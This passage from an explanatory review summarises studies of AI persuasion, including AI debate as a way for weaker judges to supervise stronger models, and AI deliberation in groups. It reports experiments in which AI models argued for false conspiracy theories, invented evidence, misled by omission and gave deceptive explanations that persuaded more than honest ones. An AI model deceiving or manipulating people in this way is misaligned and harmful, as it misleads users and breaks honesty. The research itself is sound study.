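- Other people can object. In a group of five, one person who knows that a claim is false can warn the rest.
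- Listeners often have time to ask a friend or look something up before they decide.
- A person can say only so much, and soon runs out of facts.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had both people and GPT-5 argue by text message. GPT-5 sent messages about as often as people did, but its messages were about four times as long (a median of 237 characters, compared with 56). *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with elite debaters, including four world champions.

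Jones and colleagues told participants not to use other sources and excluded those who admitted doing so. In daily life, people can search the web or ask a second chatbot, so experiments like this may overstate how easily an AI could mislead them.

### More claims, fewer of them accurate

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after talking to one of 19 AI models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

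| Change to the AI | Extra change in opinion (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, with different training after the initial stage | 3.5 |
| Instructions to give facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

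The changes that worked best also tended to increase the number of factual claims. Across instructions, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. The researchers didn't vary the number of claims separately from everything else, so instructions that produced more claims may also have persuaded people for other reasons.

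Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. With instructions to use facts, the later version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share of accurate ones fell from 78% to 62%. Conversations across all conditions averaged 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Those in the most persuasive conditions averaged 22.1 claims, 30% of them inaccurate. People in those conditions therefore received six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, but also about three times as many accurate ones.

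The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, and it became no more persuasive. However, the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too little for a strong test. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims persuaded people more than accurate ones, but if vigilance worked, inaccurate claims would persuade people less.

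Newer chatbots may make even more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which used the same persuasion instructions, counted 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the earlier research. It also found that a chatbot persuades people less if they know it is meant to persuade them.

The British experiments can't measure the truth advantage, because a policy is not true or false. A candidate isn't either, but *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) did compare an accurate AI advocate with a less accurate one. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the AI's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots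 can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

The AI had instructions to stay factual, but its statements for Trump scored 22.5 points lower on a 100-point accuracy scale than its statements for Harris. An AI did the scoring, and for each of 80 sample statements, its verdict matched the average judgment of 801 people, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. The share of people who intended to vote for the AI's candidate rose by 2.1 percentage points when it argued for Harris and 1.4 when it argued for Trump, a difference that could easily be chance. The candidates differ in many other ways, so this only hints that accuracy matters little to persuasion.

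In a similar experiment before Canada's 2025 election, intentions to vote for the conservative Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points when the AI supporting him could use facts and by 2.5 when it had to avoid them. So people respond to factual claims, but they may not be able to tell which are accurate.

### The same AI for and against conspiracy theories

The psychologist Thomas Costello, who led the experiments on talking people out of conspiracy theories, later had AI models argue for them too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In the first three experiments, a fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so the table treats arguing against a theory as arguing for the truth.

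| Model | Fall in belief when it argued against the theory | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Truth advantage (points out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 12.1 | 13.6 | −1.5 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to be accurate | 11.0 | 4.6 | +6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | −6.1 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | −2.4 |
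| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | +9.2 |

In the first two rows, a real difference of more than about four points in either direction is unlikely. The three newer models were allowed to invent evidence, and their results don't consistently favor either side. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and usually argued against them instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

An average can hide an advantage for true claims among the people who change their minds most. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The participants had also chosen theories they half believed, so they probably knew little that could help them spot a false claim. People with firmer views might have been harder to mislead.

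Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information cut the share of clearly false claims in its arguments for the theories from 23% to 6%. It also made the model much less persuasive, partly because in 15% of these conversations it didn't argue for the theory at all. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect. David Rand, who worked on this study and on the election experiments, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission." The model could do this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

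Correction worked well. After the first experiment, people who had heard the case for a theory learned that the AI had misled them, and they had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately and with an admission of deception, which real victims would seldom get.

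People were more cautious about what they would share than about what they believed. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in its favor fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for the theory, that proportion rose by only about 9 points, although belief rose by more than 20. Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care with claims that could be false because spreading them can damage their reputation. If so, concern about reputation may limit how far an AI's false claims spread, even when it doesn't stop people from believing them.

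### Questions with a right answer

Jones and colleagues measured the truth advantage more directly. Their participants, mostly psychology students, answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and were right about half the time. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor who had to defend an assigned answer, right or wrong. The table covers only conversations in which the advisor disagreed with the participant.

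| Advisor and question | Persuaded of a right answer | Persuaded of a wrong answer | Truth advantage (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI, participant unsure (experiment 1) | 76% | 82% | −6 |
| AI, participant sure, first conversation (experiments 1 and 2) | 84% | 57% | +27 |
| AI, participant sure (experiment 3, no feedback) | 81% | 48% | +33 |
| One-line message from an AI that only names an answer (experiment 3, no feedback) | 25% | 32% | −7 |
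| GPT-5, participant sure (experiment 4) | 78% | 63% | +15 |
| Another person, participant sure (experiment 4) | 65% | 33% | +32 |

The truth advantage appeared mainly when participants had been sure of their first answer. Those who were sure and right resisted the AI better than those who were sure and wrong. A one-line message produced no such gap, so stubbornness alone doesn't explain it. Something in the AI's arguments apparently helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones, as the argumentative theory predicts. But they seem to have needed some knowledge of the subject to do this, and even then the AI often talked them out of a right answer.

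The size of the advantage is uncertain. In the third experiment's first conversations, the AI persuaded 65% of people when it was right and 59% when it was wrong, a gap that could be due to chance. The difference between GPT-5 and human advisors in the fourth experiment could also be due to chance.

People learned little about the AI's reliability unless someone told them the right answers. In the second experiment, an AI that had been wrong in four conversations persuaded 89% of participants in the fifth, and one that had been right four times persuaded 90%. In the third experiment, some participants learned the right answer after each conversation. A previously reliable AI then talked 67% of them out of a right answer they had been sure of, while a previously unreliable one did so with 21%.

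Giving reasons can make a false verdict more convincing. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which an AI told people that false news headlines were true and true ones false. Its verdicts alone raised belief in the false headlines and lowered belief in the true ones. Explanations made each effect more than 40% larger. The deceptive AI was also more convincing than the honest one, as the title indicates.

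### Poor judgment or misplaced trust?

These results may mean that AI exploits weaknesses in how people evaluate arguments. A long, fluent, detailed answer may seem convincing whether or not the details are true. Or people may evaluate the arguments sensibly but trust false evidence. Hahn and Oaksford's Bayesian account of argument strength shows how this could happen.

Suppose an AI cites a leaked memo as evidence of a cover-up. An honest speaker would have an 80% chance of finding such a memo if the cover-up happened and a 20% chance if it didn't, so the memo should multiply a listener's odds by 4. A speaker who invents evidence can cite a memo in either case. A listener who starts at 50% should therefore move as follows:

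| Chance, in the listener's view, that the speaker invents evidence | Belief in the cover-up after hearing about the memo |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 80% |
| 5% | 77% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 50% |

If the memo is a fake, a listener who ends at 77% is misinformed but has weighed the argument correctly. It can be reasonable to think a fake unlikely, since Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims accurate in their fact-check. This explanation also fits the finding that people gave up the belief after a correction, when they learned that the evidence was false. It fits Costello and colleagues' finding that people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction it argued.

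But sensible trust can't explain everything. Jones and colleagues told participants that the AI might be wrong and that the study involved some deception. In their first experiment, participants saw the right answer after every conversation. Those whose AI had been wrong all four times still accepted its answer 61% of the time on a question they were unsure about, compared with the roughly 40% the researchers expected by chance. A sensible listener would have chosen the opposite answer. In the second experiment, participants without feedback noticed that the unreliable AI made more mistakes than the reliable one, yet followed it just as often.

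People who are misled by a selective use of true facts also show poor judgment. They are right to accept the facts, but they should ask what a one-sided speaker has left out, as the councillors discussing the street closure should have done. Both explanations are probably partly correct. An experiment could separate them by giving some people a reliable way to check each claim. If misplaced trust is the main problem, checking should make true conclusions much more persuasive than false ones. If false conclusions still persuade people who know which claims are true, the problem is how they evaluate the argument.

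Either way, listeners can rely on an argument instead of trusting the speaker only when they already accept its premises, as the traveller at the fork did. When an AI supplies the facts as well as the argument, they have to trust the AI.

### Two AIs before a judge

One way to help listeners is to give the AI an opponent. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and his colleagues proposed having two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker AI judges. They wanted a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The idea assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

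*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the mixed results of debate experiments. In early experiments, short debates did not make judges more accurate. In 2024, Akbir Khan and his colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the results further. But another 2024 study found that when the debaters had no such extra information, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question without one.

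Debate may also help on subjects where people already have strong opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, and human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate.

Carro and colleagues ran experiments on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Human judges first chose between a true and a false statement. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three turns, and chose again. Other judges questioned a single AI that defended one of the statements, an arrangement called consultancy.

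| What the judges saw | Right before | Right after | Change (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | −2.5 |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | +19.5 |

The change after the debate is a kind of truth advantage, since judges heard equally capable advocates for both sides and moved towards the true one. But the debate group started with an unusually low score, and some judges might have improved just by answering again. After the debate, 53 of the 92 judges answered correctly, which is neither reliably better than guessing nor clearly better than the consultancy group's final score. The evidence that debate helped is therefore weaker than the 16-point improvement suggests.

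Combining several judgments helped more than letting the judges talk. In groups that discussed the debate, 63% of members were right before the discussion and 62% afterwards. Confidence also helped predict accuracy. Carro and colleagues found that 75% of judgments made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right, though these were just over a quarter of all judgments.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that consultancy is an unfair comparison if the consultant has to defend a false answer, because an ordinary adviser would not have to lie. This objection matters for choosing a method of supervision, but less for whether people can resist a skilled liar. The paper also cites research on weaker judges supervising stronger AIs, in which debate succeeded more often than the other methods tested, but every method succeeded less often as the AI became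 stronger.

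## Do AI models gain from arguing with one another or in groups with people?

Mercier and Sperber argue that discussion works because people argue one-sidedly but judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. AI models did not evolve to persuade anyone, although they learned from text that people wrote. If they also gain from discussion, the benefit probably depends less on human psychology than on conditions any group of reasoners could meet, such as starting from different answers and recognizing a better one.

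### Three models and a jar of disks

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) adapted the procedure from the human crowd experiments for three small, cheap models from different companies: GPT-5-nano (OpenAI), Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (Google). Each model first answered alone and gave a short reason. One copy of each model then joined a chatroom, where the three exchanged messages of about seven words for up to ten rounds and tried to agree.

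In one task, the models estimated how many plastic disks a jar held from 14 photographs, with a one-euro coin beside the jar for scale. The average of a group's three first estimates was typically off by a factor of 2.8, and its consensus by a factor of 2.5. The models' private estimates also improved, from a factor of 3.0 before the discussion to 2.5 after it. Models that only saw each other's numbers improved less than models that talked (*d* = 0.24). But they revised their estimates only once, while the others had up to ten rounds, so the extra rounds may explain some of the difference. (The paper also reports effects as large as *d* = 4.75, which repeated resampling inflates, as in the earlier human study.)

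Discussion also beat averaging on two other tasks. In one, the models rated 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and the researchers compared the ratings with the human reviewers' decisions. In the other, the models forecast 44 results of the 2026 football World Cup before the matches. Their consensus forecasts were about as accurate as the prices on Polymarket, a betting market whose users had information about injuries and recent form that the models lacked.

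Greater confidence could explain part of the gain in forecasting. The researchers scored each forecast by the squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the market's favorite won, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Favorites won 35 of the 44 times. Giving every favorite a 65% chance would have scored 0.184, and giving every favorite a 75% chance would have scored 0.165. A group could therefore have improved its score by becoming more confident in the favorites, without learning anything about football.

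Three copies of the same model gained nothing from discussing the jars or the papers, which matches the earlier forecasting experiment with AI models. The argumentative theory can explain this, since members who think alike have little to correct in each other. Another possible explanation is that three copies have no best member to follow, as a mixed group does. In all three tasks, the best model's own first answers were more accurate than the mixed group's consensus, so discussion may have moved the mixed groups towards their best member's accuracy but not beyond it. That is still useful when nobody knows which model is best for a task. Gemini, for example, was the most accurate on the jars and the football but the least accurate on the papers.

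### Is it the discussion or the extra answers?

A majority vote among many answers is often more accurate than a single answer, so a debate could improve accuracy just by producing more answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) separated this effect from that of the debate itself, using 23 small models. Three copies of a model debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so the paper compared each debate with a majority vote among nine independent answers from the same model. On arithmetic, school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, single answers were right 80.4% of the time, debates 84.4% and votes 84.8%. The debates also required the models to process 3.4 times as much text as the votes.

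Mixing models did not change this. Teams of different models scored about one percentage point lower when they debated than when they only voted. *Debate or Vote* (2025) likewise attributes most of the gains from debate to voting. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that mixed teams usually do no better than the best team of identical models.

However, these questions suit voting because the models already answered most of them correctly. Voting usually fails on puzzles that most members get wrong, and averaging doesn't correct mistakes that members share. In the jar task, the average of 36 independent estimates was still less accurate than the average of 12 consensus estimates, which required the same number of models.

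Debate can also correct a wrong majority. Ferreira's mixed teams overturned 64% of the wrong majorities from the first round, compared with 43% for teams of identical models. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange of answers.

### The argumentative theory with AI debaters

In *Social Reasoning in Machines*, a master's thesis at the University of Bath, Pecher (2026) tested the argumentative theory on AI models. Four models of very different sizes answered 100 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, such as what happens to swallowed gum. Over four rounds they criticized each other's answers and revised their own, and the group's performance improved. It did not improve when the models revised alone or received irrelevant text instead of criticism. In a separate experiment, groups of four identical models did not improve either.

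Pecher also read the debates on ten of the questions. When criticism supported the right answer, the model's next answer was right about 90% of the time, compared with 53% when it didn't. The criticism may not have caused this difference, because an easy question makes both good criticism and a right answer more likely.

On the same ten questions, the thesis's table shows 14 more right answers among 160 revisions in debate than in solo revision (the text gives 18, apparently counted differently). But the largest model gave seven fewer right answers in debate. It had no stronger partner to learn from, and Pecher describes debates in which a wrong majority persuaded models that had been right. In one debate, a model persuaded the whole group that another model was a copy of itself.

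The experiment supports the claim that criticism from different reasoners can improve answers. It is weaker evidence that AI models share the human asymmetry between producing and evaluating arguments, because the critics' vigilance came at least partly from Pecher's instruction to look for flaws.

### Agreement without evaluation

Shao used 100 of the DeliData groups to test whether AI agents discuss the card task as people do. Each agent started with one participant's private answer but saw neither the solution nor the human chat. All the agents ran on the same DeepSeek model, in either ordinary chat or reasoning mode. In the 45 groups where every human had posted, the humans reached full agreement 51% of the time, compared with 85% for the agents in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode.

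A model may have learned the answer to such a famous puzzle in training, so Shao also replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" while keeping the logic the same. In another test with the original cards, he kept the agents from seeing each other's messages. The table shows how often all members of a group chose the same cards.

| Version of the task | Chat mode, right cards | Chat mode, wrong cards | Reasoning mode, right cards | Reasoning mode, wrong cards |
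| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original cards, messages hidden | 26% | 5% | 91% | 0% |
| Original cards, messages visible | 55% | 32% | 88% | 12% |
| Disguised cards, messages visible | 37% | 43% | 25% | 74% |

In chat mode, seeing the messages raised agreement on the right cards by 29 percentage points and agreement on wrong cards by 27. If the agents had judged the arguments well, discussion should have raised agreement on the right cards much more than on the wrong ones.

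In the reasoning mode, by contrast, the agents agreed on the original puzzle even without seeing each other's messages, so most of them must have solved it separately. On the disguised puzzle they agreed just as readily, but mostly on a wrong answer. Shao didn't hide the messages in that version, so the agents may have persuaded each other of it or reached it independently because they were copies of one model. Either way, their agreement wasn't evidence that any of them had checked the answer.

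*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared the DeliData groups with groups of three AI agents that started from their own answers to similar puzzles. The AI groups followed majorities more and settled on an answer earlier. When only one member had picked a particular card, people almost always brought it up, but AI agents often did not. In 543 AI groups, all three agents began with the right answer, yet in 35% of these groups at least one agent ended with a wrong answer.

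The AI groups did better than the human groups on one measure. When exactly one member began with the right answer, every member ended with it in about 52% of AI groups and 32% of human ones. The human figure includes people who never joined the chat, so it may understate how persuasive a correct argument was to those who read it.

Other experiments show that models easily give in to peers who are wrong. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), researchers told 23 models that their peers unanimously preferred a wrong answer. Models that had been right then switched on 23% of multiple-choice questions and 71% of questions that required recalling a fact. As the title indicates, making models more resistant to wrong peers also tends to make them less receptive to right ones.

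AI groups also struggle with hidden profiles. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 73% of the time when each had all the facts. When each of four agents held a crucial fact that the others lacked, the groups failed to combine them.

Researchers who want to predict what a human group would decide therefore can't simply simulate one. Shao's agents agreed too often on the card task, but in a small test based on a Japanese classroom discussion of AI in hiring, they held their assigned opinions more stubbornly than the students did. Because the error changes direction from one task to the next, researchers can't correct for it. The agents also almost never stayed silent, while about a fifth of the people did. Each agent began with a real person's answer, but only 35% in chat mode and 17%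 in reasoning mode kept it throughout.

### An AI as moderator

A moderator can help a group use what its members know without knowing the right answer. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* with 138 groups of three people, who had to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Each member knew some facts that the others lacked. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat without knowing which candidate was best. When it judged that stepping in would help, it summarized the discussion, encouraged a quiet member to speak or argued for an alternative.

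All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without AI (33%). They did so in 26 of the 46 groups where the AI wrote to the whole group (57%), and in 26 of the 46 groups where it wrote to each member privately.

Sharing more information explains only part of the improvement. Six facts about the best candidate were known to only one member. Groups mentioned an average of 1.7 of them without AI, 1.9 with private messages and 2.3 with public ones. Only the increase with public messages was statistically reliable, but both versions improved decisions equally. The AI also made unanimous votes more likely, and the main measure counted a group as successful only if its vote was unanimous. Some of the gain may therefore come from groups in which two members would otherwise have been right and one wrong.

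An earlier and larger experiment found no clear improvement in decisions. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, had 281 groups of five choose a city to host a sporting event. Some groups had GPT-4o as a moderator, and others had a human moderator, a single reminder to share information, or no help. GPT-4o increased the amount of information shared, mainly by drawing out the least active members. But neither the AI nor the human moderator significantly changed the final choice.

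In that experiment, every member's facts favored the same wrong city. In Córdova's groups, each member's facts favored a different candidate, so somebody had a reason to argue for the best one. As in the experiment with pilot applicants, having such a member may matter more than sharing more facts. The studies also differed in group size, model and instructions, and GPT-4o commented every 90 seconds whether or not the group needed it, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

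### An AI as one of the members

An AI that joins a discussion can change what people say to each other. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) ran nine online discussions with 221 students over four days. In discussions without AI members, 63% of the students received no reply. That share fell to 27% or 21% when AI members took part, depending on whether the AI had an invented personality.

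The students' own posts also became more varied. Their average similarity in meaning fell from 0.40 without AI to about 0.30 with it. This is surprising because AI models produce less varied discussions than people do. When the researchers had models continue real Reddit conversations, the similarity of the AI comments was 0.54, or 0.46 with personalities based on real users, compared with 0.23 for human comments. The AI members may have helped by asking questions and answering neglected posts rather than by contributing unusual ideas. However, the study included only nine discussions, so the topics and the particular students could have affected the result. It also did not test whether more variety led to better conclusions.

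The effect may also depend on how many members are AI. In Chen, Liu and colleagues' *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), random pairs of group members described the same abstract shape and saw each other's descriptions, repeating this for 40 rounds with changing partners. Compared with those of all-human groups, the final descriptions were 8% more alike when one member in eight was an AI, but 23% less alike when a third were AI and 14.5% less alike when half were.

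When three-quarters of its members were AI, the group again agreed strongly, but on the kind of description the AI members used. Groups with few AI members compared the shape to familiar things, such as a sitting rabbit, while groups with many AI members listed triangles and squares. People at first avoided copying partners they thought were AI, but later conformed. Nobody exchanged arguments in this game and there was no correct description, so it shows how AI members can shape a group's shared language but not how they affect its judgment.

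When a question has a right answer, an AI should help a group most if it knows things the other members don't. *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025) studied discussions of medical questions and found that both human groups and human-AI pairs gained more when the weaker member tended to be right on questions where the stronger one was unsure. Discussions among AI models alone fell short of this.

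### Helping people argue with each other

De Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, draw on the argumentative theory to propose that AI should prepare people to argue with each other. They argue that an AI is a poor opponent because it has no beliefs or stakes of its own and people may defer to it. In their proposal, each person would first form an opinion without AI. The AI would then help them express and support it, and finally raise likely objections so that they could improve their case before the group met.

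The proposal uses myside bias, but it depends on real disagreement within the group. If everyone leans the same way, better arguments for that side could make the group more extreme. Members who use the same AI might also arrive with the same arguments. De Jong and colleagues want people to start without AI partly to avoid this, but the risk returns when people use the AI to help find evidence.

They did not test the proposal, but *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment on a similar idea, in which an AI guided people's reflection on a policy before they discussed it in groups. Opinions did not shift in a different direction than in the comparison conditions, but the most extreme opinions within a group moved closer together during the discussion. This may be because people understood each other's reasons better, or because the AI gave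 them similar ways of thinking about the issue.

AI can also help a group find common ground without direct debate. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine collects people's written opinions, drafts a group statement and revises it in response to their criticism. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), it was better than human mediators at helping participants find common ground, and groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their support, but the revised ones gave minority views too much weight. These results concern approval and agreement, but a group can approve of a statement that rests on a factual mistake all its members share.
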